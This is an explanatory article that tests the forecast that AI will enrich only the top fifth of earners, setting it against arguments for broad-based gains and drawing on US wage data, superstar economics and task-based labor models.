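# Will AI enrich only the top fifth? Winner-take-all and broad-based gains tested against US wage and employment data

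## What the top-20-percent thesis claims

The top-20-percent thesis is the prediction that artificial intelligence (AI) will raise the incomes of roughly the best-off fifth of people while the other four fifths lose. It is one of several winner-take-all forecasts, in which a small group at the top gets the gains and everyone else's income stagnates or falls. The rival forecast is of broad-based gains, in which real pay (pay adjusted for inflation) rises across most of the distribution, whether or not pay gaps narrow.

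No single author originated the thesis, and the worry behind it is two centuries old. The economist David Ricardo told the British Parliament in 1819 that machinery posed no threat to workers. *Technology, Capital and Skills* (Krugman, 2026) recounts that he had changed his mind in print by 1821. The 20 percent figure came much later, from American writing about class and knowledge work. Most people who now forecast AI's effects use a smaller figure or none.

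### From the fortunate fifth to the top 0.1 percent

Robert Reich's 1991 book *The Work of Nations* divided the workforce of rich countries into three tiers: people who provide personal services, people who do routine production in factories and offices, and "symbolic analysts", such as engineers and lawyers, who solve problems by manipulating information. Reich expected technology and globalization to widen the gaps between the tiers because, as Reich told C-SPAN, container ships and satellite links let companies break up mass production and send each piece wherever it cost least. In a 2005 column for The American Prospect, Reich estimated that symbolic analysts held about 15 percent of jobs in advanced economies around 1990 and more than a fifth by 2005. Because that share is close to a fifth, people came to conflate symbolic analysts with the top fifth of incomes. By 1993 the Los Angeles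 Times' *The Other America* described a "fortunate fifth" of families with as much income as the remaining 80 percent.

Reich also narrowed his winning group within 15 years. His 2005 column separated ordinary symbolic analysts, such as accountants and programmers, from a global set of chief executives, bankers and law partners, and forecast a "chasm" between the two groups.

The thesis's other term, "winner-take-all," comes from Robert Frank and Philip Cook's *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995). The book describes markets in which slightly better performers earn vastly more than their rivals, and its argument does not depend on any fixed fraction of the population.

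Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, made intelligent machines central to the argument in *Average Is Over* (2013). His winners are people who work well with machine intelligence, plus those who can manage and market such people. A column in The Washington Examiner put this group at "about 15 percent of the population", and William Galston, in a review that The Week excerpted, wrote of an "extremely wealthy" top 10 to 15 percent. Brookings' *Not Afraid of Tyler Cowen?* summed up the losers as "everyone else", which is a little too simple because Cowen also expected people who provide personal services to the rich to do well. In a radio interview that KUNC carried, he spoke of "a thinning out of the middle class", with many people rising out of it and many others sinking into a lower-middle-class life.

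Cowen has since changed his account of who wins and who loses. In a talk reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, he named Manhattan lawyers, strategy consultants and finance partners as the people who might lose. The winners in this account are those who take initiative and learn how AI works, including immigrants and workers in developing countries. Cowen expects no mass unemployment.

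Richard Reeves, then at the Brookings Institution, drew attention to the top 20 percent in *Dream Hoarders* (2017), a book that was not about AI. He argued that the slogan "We are the 99 percent" excused the upper middle class too easily. According to The Nation's *We Are the 99 Percent*, Reeves's top fifth began at a household income of about $117,000, and its total income grew by $4 trillion between 1979 and 2013, $1 trillion more than the growth for everyone else combined. The economist John Quiggin had argued the opposite in a 2011 post, republished in John Q's *Percentiles* (2018). He said that the 19 percent just below the top 1 percent had barely held their share of national income, and that the real shift was from the bottom 80 percent to the top 1 percent.

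Both can be right, because whether the top fifth "pulled away" depends on whether one counts dollars or shares, and on whether the top 1 percent stays in the group. By Reeves's figures, the top 1 percent took a third of the top fifth's gains, so the next 19 percent received around $2.7 trillion of the $7 trillion total, or 38 percent. A group that already had 38 percent of all income would receive 38 percent of the gains without its share changing.

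AI-era versions of the thesis usually describe a much smaller winning group. In *Post-AI Jobs Will Go to a Tiny Sliver*, the technology commentator Daniel Miessler (2026) expects AI to create plenty of new jobs but thinks they will go to 1 to 5 percent of the US population, a number he admits is a guess. Former Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau warned of trouble if the top 1 percent keep pulling ahead, Fortune (2026) reported in April. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, gave no number but predicted that the rich would use AI to replace workers, with mass unemployment and soaring profits. In a September 2025 interview that Fortune later quoted, he said: "It will make a few people much richer and most people poorer."

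The smallest proposed group of winners comes from Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, but its size is doubtful. Business Today's *'Next 15 years will be hell...'* (2025) quoted him as saying that anyone outside the top 0.1 percent is "a peasant", and Anseel repeated the figure in *Will AI make a few people much richer, but most people poorer?* A transcript of the same interview in The Singju Post (2025) has "top 1%", a group ten times as large. The transcript is unofficial and full of mishearings (the physicist Max Tegmark appears as "Max Tedmar"), so it can't settle which figure is right. Just before giving the figure, Gawdat had argued that AI will make differences in human ability irrelevant, because a few dozen IQ points won't matter once everyone can borrow thousands. He expected the best software developers to keep their jobs "for a while", after which the money and power would go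 to whoever owns the AI platforms.

Some pessimistic versions depart from this pattern. Fortune (2026) reported in January on a warning from Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, that wages would rise at the top, demand for local and manual services would rise at the bottom, and the middle would be squeezed. The MilSource's *Could AI make wealth inequality worse?* (2023) quotes Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, who saw the danger in human-like AI that substitutes for the many "nonsuperstar workers" while adding to the market power of a few. Sun (2026), in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, reports that most people the writer knows in the AI industry think the median person is "screwed", a forecast that doesn't specify who would gain.

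### Barr's two scenarios

In a speech on July 14, 2026, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr described a good and a bad future with AI and declined to choose between them (Barr 2026). The bad one involves two separate mechanisms, displacement and market concentration. Some earlier waves of technology favored the educated, but AI could displace young graduates as well as less skilled workers, since it copies much of what a new graduate can do. Markets could become concentrated because AI development rewards scale in data and computing power, and because AI speeds up the building of the next AI, so a few firms could pull away from the rest. Investment returns would then go mainly to those firms' owners. Companies with poorer access to the best systems would see slower productivity growth, and their employees would fall behind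 too.

In the good scenario, competition turns the same AI technology into a cheap commodity, and people who never had a tutor, a programmer or an accountant get something close to one. Barr cites research in which less experienced workers gained the most from AI assistance, and adds that big technological advances have tended to create new kinds of jobs.

In a Federal Reserve survey cited in the speech, 43 percent of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, against 10 percent of those with a high school degree or less. Low usage is an advantage for the less educated group if AI mostly does people's work for them (automation), but a disadvantage if it mostly makes people faster at their own work (augmentation). The usage gap alone therefore doesn't show which way incomes will go.

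### Atkinson's three replies

In *No, AI Will Not Skyrocket Income Inequality*, Robert Atkinson (2026) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, disputes three arguments that AI will sharply increase income inequality.

Atkinson rejects the argument that a handful of AI companies will capture the economy's profits. He says these companies sell a tool, which hotels, insurers and car makers will buy while staying in their own businesses, and that they must compete for those customers. This reply works well against Atkinson's extreme case, in which three or four firms take $75 trillion a year, but less well against Barr's concentration scenario, in which the competition among AI firms that Atkinson relies on weakens.

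Atkinson also rejects the idea that AI will do every job, listing undertakers, plumbers, nurses, chefs and kindergarten teachers as workers whom robots will not replace. Where automation does remove jobs, Atkinson argues, it lowers prices, and people spend the savings on other things, which creates work elsewhere. This is a serious argument against fears of permanent mass unemployment, but it leaves open what the new work pays. Reich's 2005 column described displaced production workers and new immigrants moving into personal services faster than demand for those services grew, and said pay there was "low and falling".

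Brookings had argued that AI could widen inequality by raising productivity most among well-paid knowledge workers, and found that the potential boost peaks in occupations paying around $90,000 a year. Atkinson's last reply is that the effect would be the opposite, because if AI eliminated half the jobs of lawyers, consultants and psychiatrists, there would be fewer high earners and everyone else would pay less for their services.

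Brookings and Atkinson disagree about what AI does to expert work. Brookings assumes that AI augments lawyers, while Atkinson assumes that it automates their work. Atkinson's conclusion also requires law firms to pass the savings on to clients as lower fees, but the remaining partners might prefer to keep them. Atkinson doesn't address where the displaced lawyers go next, and some would presumably compete for lower-paid jobs.

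Fortune (2026) reported in September on a Morgan Stanley analysis that found median pay of $97,000 in the occupations most exposed to AI, against $46,000 in the least exposed. The bank's economists nonetheless thought affluent Americans might be "safer than advertised", because the top 20 percent of earners hold 87 percent of directly owned shares. A consultant who lost their job could still come out ahead through investment gains, but only with a large enough portfolio.

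### Pay, income, wealth and fifths

People arguing about the thesis often switch from one measure to another. In his 2005 column, for instance, Reich used a wealth figure to support a forecast about income gaps.

Suppose a household's only worker is paid a wage of $28 an hour. Over 2,000 hours in a year, the worker's earnings are $56,000. "Pay" here can mean the wage or the earnings, but never a return on investments. If the household also receives $4,000 in dividends and interest, its income is $60,000. Any government benefits would count as income too. The household's wealth is what it owns on a given day, minus its debts. If the wage then rises 10 percent while prices rise 15 percent, real pay falls by about 4 percent.

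Five households, ordered by income, can each represent one fifth (or quintile) of the population. The middle household is at the 50th percentile, the median. The richest represents the middle of the top fifth, which is the 90th percentile, meaning its income is higher than that of 90 percent of households. Dividing its income by the median gives the percentile ratio P90/P50. The table shows one starting distribution and three possible futures, in thousands of inflation-adjusted dollars.

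| Household | Today | A: all gain, the top most | B: only the top gains | C: the top loses, the rest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 20 | 22 | 18 | 22 |
| Second | 30 | 33 | 27 | 33 |
| Middle | 40 | 44 | 36 | 44 |
| Fourth | 60 | 66 | 54 | 66 |
| Top fifth | 100 | 135 | 165 | 85 |
| Total | 250 | 300 | 300 | 250 |
| Top fifth's share | 40% | 45% | 55% | 34% |
| P90/P50 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

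Future B is the top-20-percent thesis. Future C is roughly what Atkinson expects if AI automates the professions. In future A the gaps widen, but every household is at least 10 percent better off, so the gains are broad-based.

The results in any real version of this table would depend on whether it ranks workers by pay or households by income. A couple who earn $60,000 each clear Reeves's $117,000 threshold together, though neither has a remarkable salary. The top fifth can also contain different people in different years. If AI ruins a generation of law partners and enriches the same number of newcomers, as Cowen now half expects, the top fifth's share need not change.

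### Four claims in one

The thesis bundles together four claims, and each needs its own test.

1. The top fifth's share of income rises.
2. The real pay of the other four fifths falls.
3. The winners are elite workers, or else the owners of capital.
4. AI is the cause.

The first can be true while the second is false, as future A shows. Barr's historical example is the internet, which broadly raised living standards and probably also widened inequality, since it helped accountants more than construction workers. Reeves's figures give weaker support. The bottom four fifths gained $3 trillion in total while the top fifth gained $4 trillion, but a total can grow simply because there are more households, and The Nation describes those four fifths as having "treaded water". The top share can also rise when every household loses. If the lower four households lose 10 percent, as in future B, but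 the top one also loses 5 percent, its share still rises from 40 to 41 percent.

The second claim is the more alarming one, but fewer forecasters commit to it than the headlines suggest. Hinton does, predicting "most people poorer". Reich forecast wider gaps, which is only the first claim. In Georgieva's version, demand for work at the bottom rises and the losses fall on the middle, so the second claim fails for at least part of the lower four fifths.

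The forecasters disagree on the third claim. Miessler, and Cowen in 2013, expect the winners to be exceptionally capable workers, whose gains would appear in wage data. In Hinton's forecast the winners gain through profits, as they eventually do in Gawdat's. Those gains would barely appear in wage data and would show up instead in the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. A study that finds no change in top salaries would therefore be evidence against Miessler's forecast but not against Hinton's.

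The fourth claim is the easiest to take for granted. American incomes were diverging decades before people used AI chatbots, and Reich blamed globalization as well as technology. Anseel attributes what Gawdat and Hinton predict to two trends that AI speeds up: the growing importance of finance in the economy and the concentration of technology in a few firms. If the top fifth's share rises over the next few years, some of that rise would probably have happened without AI. Testing the claim means comparing people whose work AI has changed with similar people whose work it has not, over the same years.

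## Why technology can concentrate pay among a few

AI can cause a winner-take-all pattern only if some mechanism directs the gains to a few people. "The Economics of Superstars" (1981), by the economist Sherwin Rosen, describes the best-known one. Rosen argued that the top performers in some fields earn much more than rivals who are almost as good because buyers prefer the better performer and technology can let one performer serve an enormous market.

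### Rosen's model, step by step

Suppose two instructors teach the same accounting class. Students value the weaker instructor's lesson at $100 and the better instructor's at $105, a talent gap of 5 percent. Attending either lesson costs each student $80 in time and travel.

Students will therefore pay up to $20 for the weaker instructor and $25 for the better one, so a 5 percent gap in talent becomes a 25 percent gap in price. The price gap is larger because each lesson also takes $80 worth of the student's time. Two mediocre lessons would take that time twice, which makes them a poor replacement for one good lesson. Economists call this imperfect substitution.

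In a classroom with 30 seats, the instructors take in $600 and $750 per lesson, still a 25 percent gap. When both teach online, each additional student costs a little more to find and support than the last, and each instructor keeps expanding until the next student would cost as much as he or she pays. The better instructor collects $25 per student instead of $20, so that instructor can profitably take on more students. With more students and a higher price, the better instructor now earns over 25 percent more, even after costs.

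How far an instructor's earnings pull ahead depends on how quickly costs rise with audience size. Let *e* be the percentage by which an instructor expands the audience when the price rises by 1 percent. If *e* is constant, the audience is proportional to price^*e*, and earnings after costs are proportional to price^(1+*e*).

| *e* | Better instructor's audience, as a multiple of the weaker one's | Better instructor's earnings, as a multiple of the weaker one's |
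|---|---|---|
| 0 (a full classroom) | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| 9 | 7.5 | 9.3 |

Cheaper copying means a higher *e*. At *e* = 4, an instructor who is 5 percent better earns three times as much.

This explains wide pay gaps, but it doesn't by itself make anyone poorer. People lose income because the number of students is limited. If one instructor can teach 50,000 people and demand for accounting lessons hardly grows, many classrooms will close.

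Economists also disagree about how much talent matters. Rosen thought that stars are better, but by much less than their pay suggests. In *Stardom and Talent*, Adler (2005) wrote that the field had no agreed account of how talent relates to success. In Adler's theory, people enjoy an artist more when they can discuss the artist with others, so one of several equally talented performers can become a star through luck.

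### Who could become a superstar by using AI

Rosen's result requires cheap copying, imperfect substitution and quality that buyers can easily compare. If one of these is missing, some people may still become stars, but a tiny lead in quality may no longer be enough.

Few occupations in which people use AI meet all three conditions. Independent app developers, musicians and makers of online courses come closest. Their products cost almost nothing to copy, and ratings and rankings make them easy to compare. AI could extend their reach by doing the programming, illustration or customer support that used to require a team.

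AI's effect on pay is harder to predict for lawyers and consultants. Law partners can take on only as many cases as they can supervise. AI that drafts documents would raise that limit, so a star partner could take on work that now goes to colleagues. But clients often can't tell a slightly better lawyer from a slightly worse one, even after the case is over, so they may not move their work to the star. Nurses and plumbers still work on one patient or one kitchen at a time, even if AI does their paperwork.

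AI could also reduce superstars' pay advantage by making nearly equal quality abundant. If AI helps the weaker instructor prepare and students now value those lessons at $104, the prices become $24 and $25. At *e* = 4, the better instructor then earns only 23 percent more than the weaker one, instead of three times as much.

The result is very different if AI competes with the instructors. If a free AI tutor offers lessons that take just as long and are worth $95, students will pay at most $5 for the weaker human and $10 for the better one. At *e* = 4, the better instructor earns 32 times as much as the weaker one, but about 99 percent less than before the AI tutor arrived. A rising pay ratio therefore doesn't necessarily mean that top earners are paid more.

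### Superstar firms

Firms can be superstars too. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) tried to explain why workers' share of national income had fallen in the United States and many other countries. In their model, a firm's labor share equals a constant divided by its markup (its price divided by the cost of making one more unit). The most productive firms tend to have the highest markups and therefore the lowest labor shares.

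The overall labor share can then fall even if no firm changes the share of value added it pays to workers. If the constant is 0.6, a firm with a markup of 1.2 pays workers 50 percent of its value added, and a firm with a markup of 1.5 pays them 40 percent. When the two firms are the same size, the overall labor share is 45 percent. If the high-markup firm grows to four fifths of the market, the overall share drops to 42 percent.

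Autor and colleagues tested this with US Economic Census data from 1982 to 2012, covering six sectors that make up about 80 percent of employment and output. Sales became more concentrated in all six. In the average retail industry, the four largest firms' share of sales rose by about 2.3 percentage points every five years. Labor's share fell most where concentration rose most. In manufacturing, when the top four firms' share rose 10 percentage points, payroll's share of value added tended to fall by about 1.5 points. Most of the overall decline in labor's share came from business moving to firms with low labor shares, rather than from a fall at the typical firm.

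The relationship disappeared when Autor and colleagues measured concentration by employment instead of sales. Companies like Google and Facebook sell a great deal with relatively few workers. Even if such firms shared their gains generously with staff, the people who benefited would be a much smaller group than the top fifth.

The cause of the concentration is less certain. Autor and colleagues favor explanations in which competition or technology rewards the most productive firms. They doubt that weak US antitrust enforcement is the main reason, because Europe had similar trends under stricter enforcement and the industries that concentrated most also had faster productivity growth. But in their own theory, tougher competition could raise or lower the overall labor share. It also lowers each firm's markup, which raises that firm's labor share, so the overall share falls only if productivity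 is extremely unequal across firms.

In a model by the economist Pablo Mileni Munari, automating a task has a fixed cost, which large firms can spread over more output. These firms automate, cut prices and take customers from rivals, whose workers suffer. The model would apply to AI if using it well takes a costly reorganization of the business, but much less if a chatbot subscription is enough.

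### Pay gaps between employers

A falling labor share doesn't show whether some workers' pay is pulling away from others', so researchers also need to know who works where. *Firming Up Inequality* (Song, Price and colleagues, 2016) uses the uncapped earnings records that US employers file with the Social Security Administration. Between 1981 and 2013, the variance of log earnings, a measure of how spread out pay is, rose by 19 points. Growing gaps between firms accounted for 13 of these points and growing gaps inside firms for 6. Real earnings for workers at the top 1 percent rose by 94 percent, but their coworkers' pay also rose by about 70 percent.

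The revised version of the paper, *Firming Up Inequality* (2018), found no increase in the spread of firm-specific pay after accounting for who worked at each firm. This rules out the explanation that successful firms had started paying everyone more. Instead, high-wage workers had moved to high-wage firms, and similar workers had increasingly clustered together. If a bank hands its cleaning to a contractor, for example, average pay at the bank rises and the gap between firms widens, even if the cleaners earn the same as before.

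Wilmers and Aeppli (2021), in *Consolidated Advantage*, found a related pattern in more recent data. Up to two thirds of the rise in wage inequality since 1999 came from people in high-paying occupations increasingly working at high-paying workplaces.

By contrast, in companies with at least 10,000 employees, which had about a fifth of US workers, Song and colleagues found that median earnings fell by an average of 7 percent from 1981 to 2013, while earnings at the 90th percentile rose 11 percent. The split within these firms is close to the economy-wide split in the top-20-percent thesis.

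### Which firms adopt AI

In Barr's pessimistic scenario, a few firms with the best AI leave the rest behind. The economist Joseba Martinez argues in London Business School's *AI's impact depends on which firms adopt it* that automation's effect on wages depends on which firms in an industry it spreads to. The least productive firms pay the least, and their pay sets a floor for wages across the industry. When these firms adopt better technology, they can pay more, so other employers have to pay more too, and workers' share of income rises. When only the leading firms advance, they take more of the profits without necessarily raising most people's wages.

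The underlying model concerns automation in general. Martinez (2021), in *Putty-Clay Automation*, found that progress at the frontier alone would shift activity toward workplaces with low labor shares, much as Autor and colleagues observed. Even within US manufacturing, Martinez reports a sixfold difference in robot adoption between the highest- and lowest-adopting firms. He wants policy to help lagging businesses catch up, according to London Business School's *How AI is widening the productivity gap* (2025). The optimistic half of the argument assumes that laggards use AI to become more productive while still needing workers. A laggard that used AI to replace most of its staff would do little to support the lowest wages.

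AI hiring has become more concentrated, which may mean that AI expertise is collecting in a few firms. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) traced job moves in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022, using a database of about 535 million employment records. The 10 percent of firms that hired the most AI workers made 73.0 percent of AI hires in 2022, up from 55.8 percent in 2010.

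The same measure for non-AI hires was around 83 percent throughout, so AI hiring had been unusually spread out and was becoming more like ordinary hiring. That makes the increase weaker evidence of a winner-take-all market. The leading firms in AI hiring also changed more often. On average, 72.6 percent of the most central US firms in the AI network kept that position from one year to the next, against 90.5 percent in the non-AI network. Firms that had already hired many AI workers attracted slightly more than a proportional share of new ones, which did not happen in other hiring. These data stop in 2022, just as the generative AI boom began, and they track jobs rather than pay.

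### Narrower gaps on the task, wider gaps in the market

Experiments often find that AI helps novices most, which seems to contradict these stories about stars. Chen and Meng (2026), in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, argue that both can be true. In their model, AI makes workers more equal at a task and so moves value from skill to things AI can't copy, such as a firm's private data, computing power and customer base. A few firms own most of these assets.

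AI narrows the relative gap between workers on a task when it adds the same amount to everyone's output. If a novice produces 60 units and an expert 100, and AI adds 50 to each, the expert's lead shrinks from 67 percent to 36 percent. This equalizing effect fails if AI mainly amplifies expertise, which Chen and Meng think may happen in areas such as complex legal strategy or difficult medical diagnosis.

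The other half concerns firms. Profits in the model rise with a firm's assets, and AI makes them rise more steeply. Under Chen and Meng's central estimates, a firm with ten times a competitor's assets would earn about twice the competitor's profit before AI and about five times as much after it. Workers benefit only if firms pass on part of their profits as higher pay, which economists call rent sharing. Chen and Meng assume that 10 percent more profit brings 2 percent more pay. The larger firm would then pay otherwise identical workers about 39 percent more than its competitor, up from 16 percent before AI.

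Whether AI concentrates pay depends partly on what kind of product it becomes. If good AI requires a lot of private capital, the gaps between firms widen. If it becomes a cheap commodity, as in Barr's good scenario, the effect reverses and wage inequality falls. With proprietary AI, the result also depends on rent sharing, or how much of a firm's profits go to its workers. Chen and Meng find that inequality rises only when a 10 percent increase in profits raises pay by more than about 1.7 percent, and published estimates range from 0.7 to 2.5 percent.

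Sharing profits with workers increases inequality in the model because it measures inequality in wages, which leave out any profits that stay with shareholders. In some of the "equalizing" cases, the owners of capital could therefore be taking nearly everything.

The model can't predict whether inequality will rise. Its central estimate is an increase of 0.005 in the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone earns the same) to 1 (one person earns everything). But Chen and Meng tuned the model to match six figures, including that 0.005. When they left it out, the estimate became a decrease of 0.009. They acknowledge this and present the paper as a description of a mechanism.

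The history of US pay is also a problem for the half of the argument that predicts concentration. Chen and Meng cite *Firming Up Inequality*, by Song and colleagues, as evidence that gaps between firms drive inequality. But in Chen and Meng's model, the gaps grow because rich firms pay comparable workers more, and *Firming Up Inequality* did not find this happening between 1978 and 2013. AI would therefore have to start the process.

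Chen and Meng also studied wages in 635 US occupations using the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational wage survey for May 2019 and May 2023. They related the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of pay in each occupation to an index of AI exposure, which estimates how much of the work overlaps with what AI can do. In 2023, more exposed occupations had wider pay gaps, the opposite of what the equalizing half predicts. About two thirds of this relationship disappeared once they controlled for median pay and compared occupations within the same broad group. Professional jobs are more exposed to AI, and their pay was always more spread out.

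Changes over time are more informative. In the average occupation, the ratio of high to low pay fell by roughly 10 percent between 2019 and 2023. Without controls, the ratio fell slightly less in occupations more exposed to AI, but the difference was not statistically significant among occupations in the same broad group.

Chen and Meng rightly don't count this as evidence against their model. ChatGPT had been public for about six months by May 2023, and an exposure index doesn't measure who was using it. Every occupation also mixes tasks on which AI narrows skill gaps with tasks on which it doesn't. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomized experiment published in August, adds another complication, which is that inequality can persist or grow even where AI levels performance on a task if some people adopt it and use it better than others.

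## What task-based models predict for wages

Economists who forecast AI's effect on wages often start from the tasks that make up a job. A plumber fixes pipes, but also diagnoses faults, estimates costs, orders parts and explains the problem to the customer. AI might do one of these tasks without the plumber, speed up another and leave the rest unchanged.

*Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) reviews the standard version of this framework, in which employers give each task to whichever worker or machine has the advantage in it. Technology can make workers more productive, make machines more productive, let machines take over tasks from people, or create new tasks. Some recent models add simplification, in which a tool lowers the skill a task requires.

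### How each change reaches the paycheck

Consider an insurance claims handler who spends half the day on forms and the other half judging disputed claims.

If AI automates the forms that take up half of an insurance claims handler's day, the handler can spend the whole day on disputes and get through twice as many claims. If the number of claims stays the same, insurers will need only half as many handlers. If cheaper insurance brings in more customers, fewer jobs will disappear. Pay could rise because each remaining handler produces more, or fall because more people are competing for each job.

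Augmentation, by contrast, can raise real pay across the economy without doing much for the occupation that uses it. Suppose AI makes every handler 25 percent more productive, and customers buy more as prices fall but spend the same total amount. Output rises 25 percent and the price falls 20 percent, so each handler brings in as much money as before. Handlers get no raise relative to other workers, but everyone's insurance is cheaper.

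With simplification, AI explains the policy wording and suggests a ruling, so a newcomer can judge disputes that used to require ten years' experience. The newcomer's output rises a lot, while the veteran's barely rises. Employment in the occupation tends to grow, and the veteran's pay advantage shrinks.

### Easy tasks and expert tasks

Automation can also raise or lower the skill a job requires, depending on which tasks it removes. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that when machines take over an occupation's easy tasks, the remaining work is harder, so fewer people qualify for it and those who do earn more. When machines take over the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so employment grows and pay falls.

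The main example is two clerical occupations, accounting clerks and inventory clerks, that looked equally likely to disappear 40 years ago. Software took over accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic but left them the difficult reconciliations. Their wages rose 39 percent and their employment fell 32 percent. Inventory clerks lost the tracking and pricing calculations that had required training, and kept the counting and stocking. Their wages fell 13 percent and their employment grew 175 percent.

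Online shopping must explain some of the boom in inventory work. But higher demand alone would have raised pay, so the fall in pay suggests that the job also became easier to enter.

Autor and Thompson followed 303 US occupations from 1980 to 2018 and measured the expertise each required by how specialized the vocabulary in its task descriptions was. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18 percent, and its employment tended to fall. Separately from changes in expertise, occupations that lost tasks tended to lose both pay and jobs.

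These are averages for occupations, so they also reflect changes in who works in each one. For example, suppose ten clerks earn $20 an hour. If the job gets easier, ten people who earned $14 elsewhere might join at $17, while the original ten drop to $18. Average pay in the occupation would fall 12.5 percent, even though half of its workers got a 21 percent raise. A falling average is therefore a poor sign of who lost, and a rising one can also mislead if it rises only because the least skilled people left.

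Autor and Thompson's history helps explain why computers could widen pay gaps. In professional and technical jobs, routine tasks were often the easy ones, such as data entry, so computers made those jobs more exclusive. In basic clerical and assembly work, the routine tasks were often the ones that required the most expertise. AI could make professional jobs less exclusive, because it learns from examples and can do work whose rules nobody can write down. If it does the expert part of a lawyer's job, the result would resemble Atkinson's forecast of fewer high earners, but if it does only the document review, the lawyers who remain could earn more.

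Autor and Thompson expect some of both. They also expect new kinds of expertise to appear, but warn that these usually benefit people other than those whose expertise has lost its value.

### Althoff and Reichardt's forecast

*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) gives the most detailed forecast of broad-based gains. In its model of the US labor market, AI automates, augments and simplifies tasks, and workers respond by changing occupations and learning new skills.

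The 19,530 tasks come from O\*NET, a US database of occupations. Large language models rated how much manual, math, social, technical and verbal skill each task requires, from 1 to 7. The workers come from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979, which tested young Americans' abilities and then followed their jobs and wages for decades.

Language models also estimated how AI could affect each task under slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the moderate scenario, AI saves an average of 25 percent of workers' time and can do 22 percent of tasks on its own. Its most common effect on skill requirements is to lower them by one step.

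Althoff and Reichardt then looked for the parameter values that best explain the wages and occupations in the survey. One of the most important is the penalty for being underqualified. If a worker is *d* steps short of a task's requirement in one skill, the model multiplies their productivity on that task by exp(−0.044 × *d*²). Being one step short reduces output on the task by 4 percent, two steps by 16 percent and three steps by 33 percent.

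Under this formula, simplification reduces inequality. If AI lowers the requirement by one step, a worker who was three steps short is now two steps short and produces about 25 percent more, while a worker who already met the requirement gains nothing.

The estimated average wage gain has changed between drafts. It was 24 percent in Althoff and Reichardt's November 2025 draft, 21 percent in an abstract that Marginal Revolution's *AI, labor markets, and wages* (2026) reprinted in January, and 28 percent in the moderate scenario of the June 2026 version. In that scenario, the ratio of 90th-percentile pay to 10th-percentile pay falls by 24 percent, so a ratio of 4 would become about 3. The ratio falls by 13 percent if AI progress is slow and by 33 percent if it is rapid. The lowest-paid workers get the largest raises, and pay at the 99th percentile barely changes.

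Most of the average wage gain comes from augmentation, which adds 22 percent, and automation, which adds 8 percent. Simplification subtracts 3 percent, because people in the model learn by doing tasks that are slightly too hard for them, and AI leaves fewer of those tasks. But simplification accounts for the whole fall in inequality, which would rise slightly without it.

The model also reproduces Autor and Thompson's pattern. Architecture and engineering are among the occupations with the largest gains in employment and the largest falls in average pay. Building cleaning and maintenance has the largest rise in average pay, and its employment falls.

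Other task-based models also predict gains for many workers. *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an International Monetary Fund paper by Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), finds that AI could reduce wage inequality, unlike earlier automation, because it may disrupt high-income jobs. RFBerlin's *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?* predicts real wage gains in every occupation. It extrapolates productivity gains measured among management consultants to other jobs based on their AI exposure, which the researchers acknowledge is a strong assumption.

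### What happens when using AI is costly

The 28 percent gain assumes that everyone adopts AI at no cost. Althoff and Reichardt also ran the model with adoption costs, which they inferred from 2024 surveys of who used AI at work. These costs equal 28 percent of output for the slowest learners and 22 percent for the fastest.

Inequality still falls, by 15 percent instead of 24, but the average wage gain drops from 28 percent to 0.3 percent. With average pay nearly flat and the gap between high and low pay shrinking this much, many higher earners are almost certainly losing pay. This result is closer to future C in the first section's table, in which the top loses and the rest gain, than to a future in which everyone gains.

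Althoff and Reichardt consider these estimates conservative because adoption should get cheaper as the technology matures. That seems right, but the forecast of large raises then depends on how much cheaper it gets. *Study*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute that funded the work, mentions that slower adoption among less skilled workers doesn't undo the equalizing effect, but it omits how adoption costs affect the average raise.

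### Do the model's assumptions hold?

Lazarevski (2026), an economist who works on AI at the drug company Pfizer, argues in *The Great AI Displacement* that more realistic assumptions could reverse the result. Lazarevski expects pay to surge for top cognitive professionals, hold steady for skilled trades and talented creative workers, and collapse for a large group of displaced office workers.

One of his objections is that nobody in the model is ever unemployed, which Althoff and Reichardt acknowledge. Total employment is fixed in their model, even though some occupations lose more than half their workers, so the model can't be evidence against mass job loss. Its predictions of where those workers go are also unreliable. The correlation between predicted and actual moves is 0.56 across 22 broad occupational groups and only 0.20 across detailed occupations.

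Lazarevski also objects that the model assumes employers compete so hard for workers that pay always matches what a worker produces. He argues that in practice employers would keep part of the gains, and would keep a larger part from low-skilled workers because they are easier to replace. Bivens and Zipperer (2024), in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, likewise blame weak wage growth on employers' power rather than technology.

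Employers probably do have this power, but they would have to use it very unevenly to prevent the predicted fall in wage inequality. If AI would raise a low-paid worker's wage by 45 percent and a well-paid worker's by 10 percent, the ratio of the higher wage to the lower would fall by 24 percent, as in the model. To keep the ratio unchanged, employers would have to hold back 35 of the low-paid worker's 45 points and none of the well-paid worker's 10. The objection is stronger against the claim that workers as a whole will gain, because whatever employers hold back becomes profit, and the model covers only wages.

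The model already includes Lazarevski's third point, that simplification brings more competition for each job. That competition is why relative pay falls in the occupations that AI makes easier to enter.

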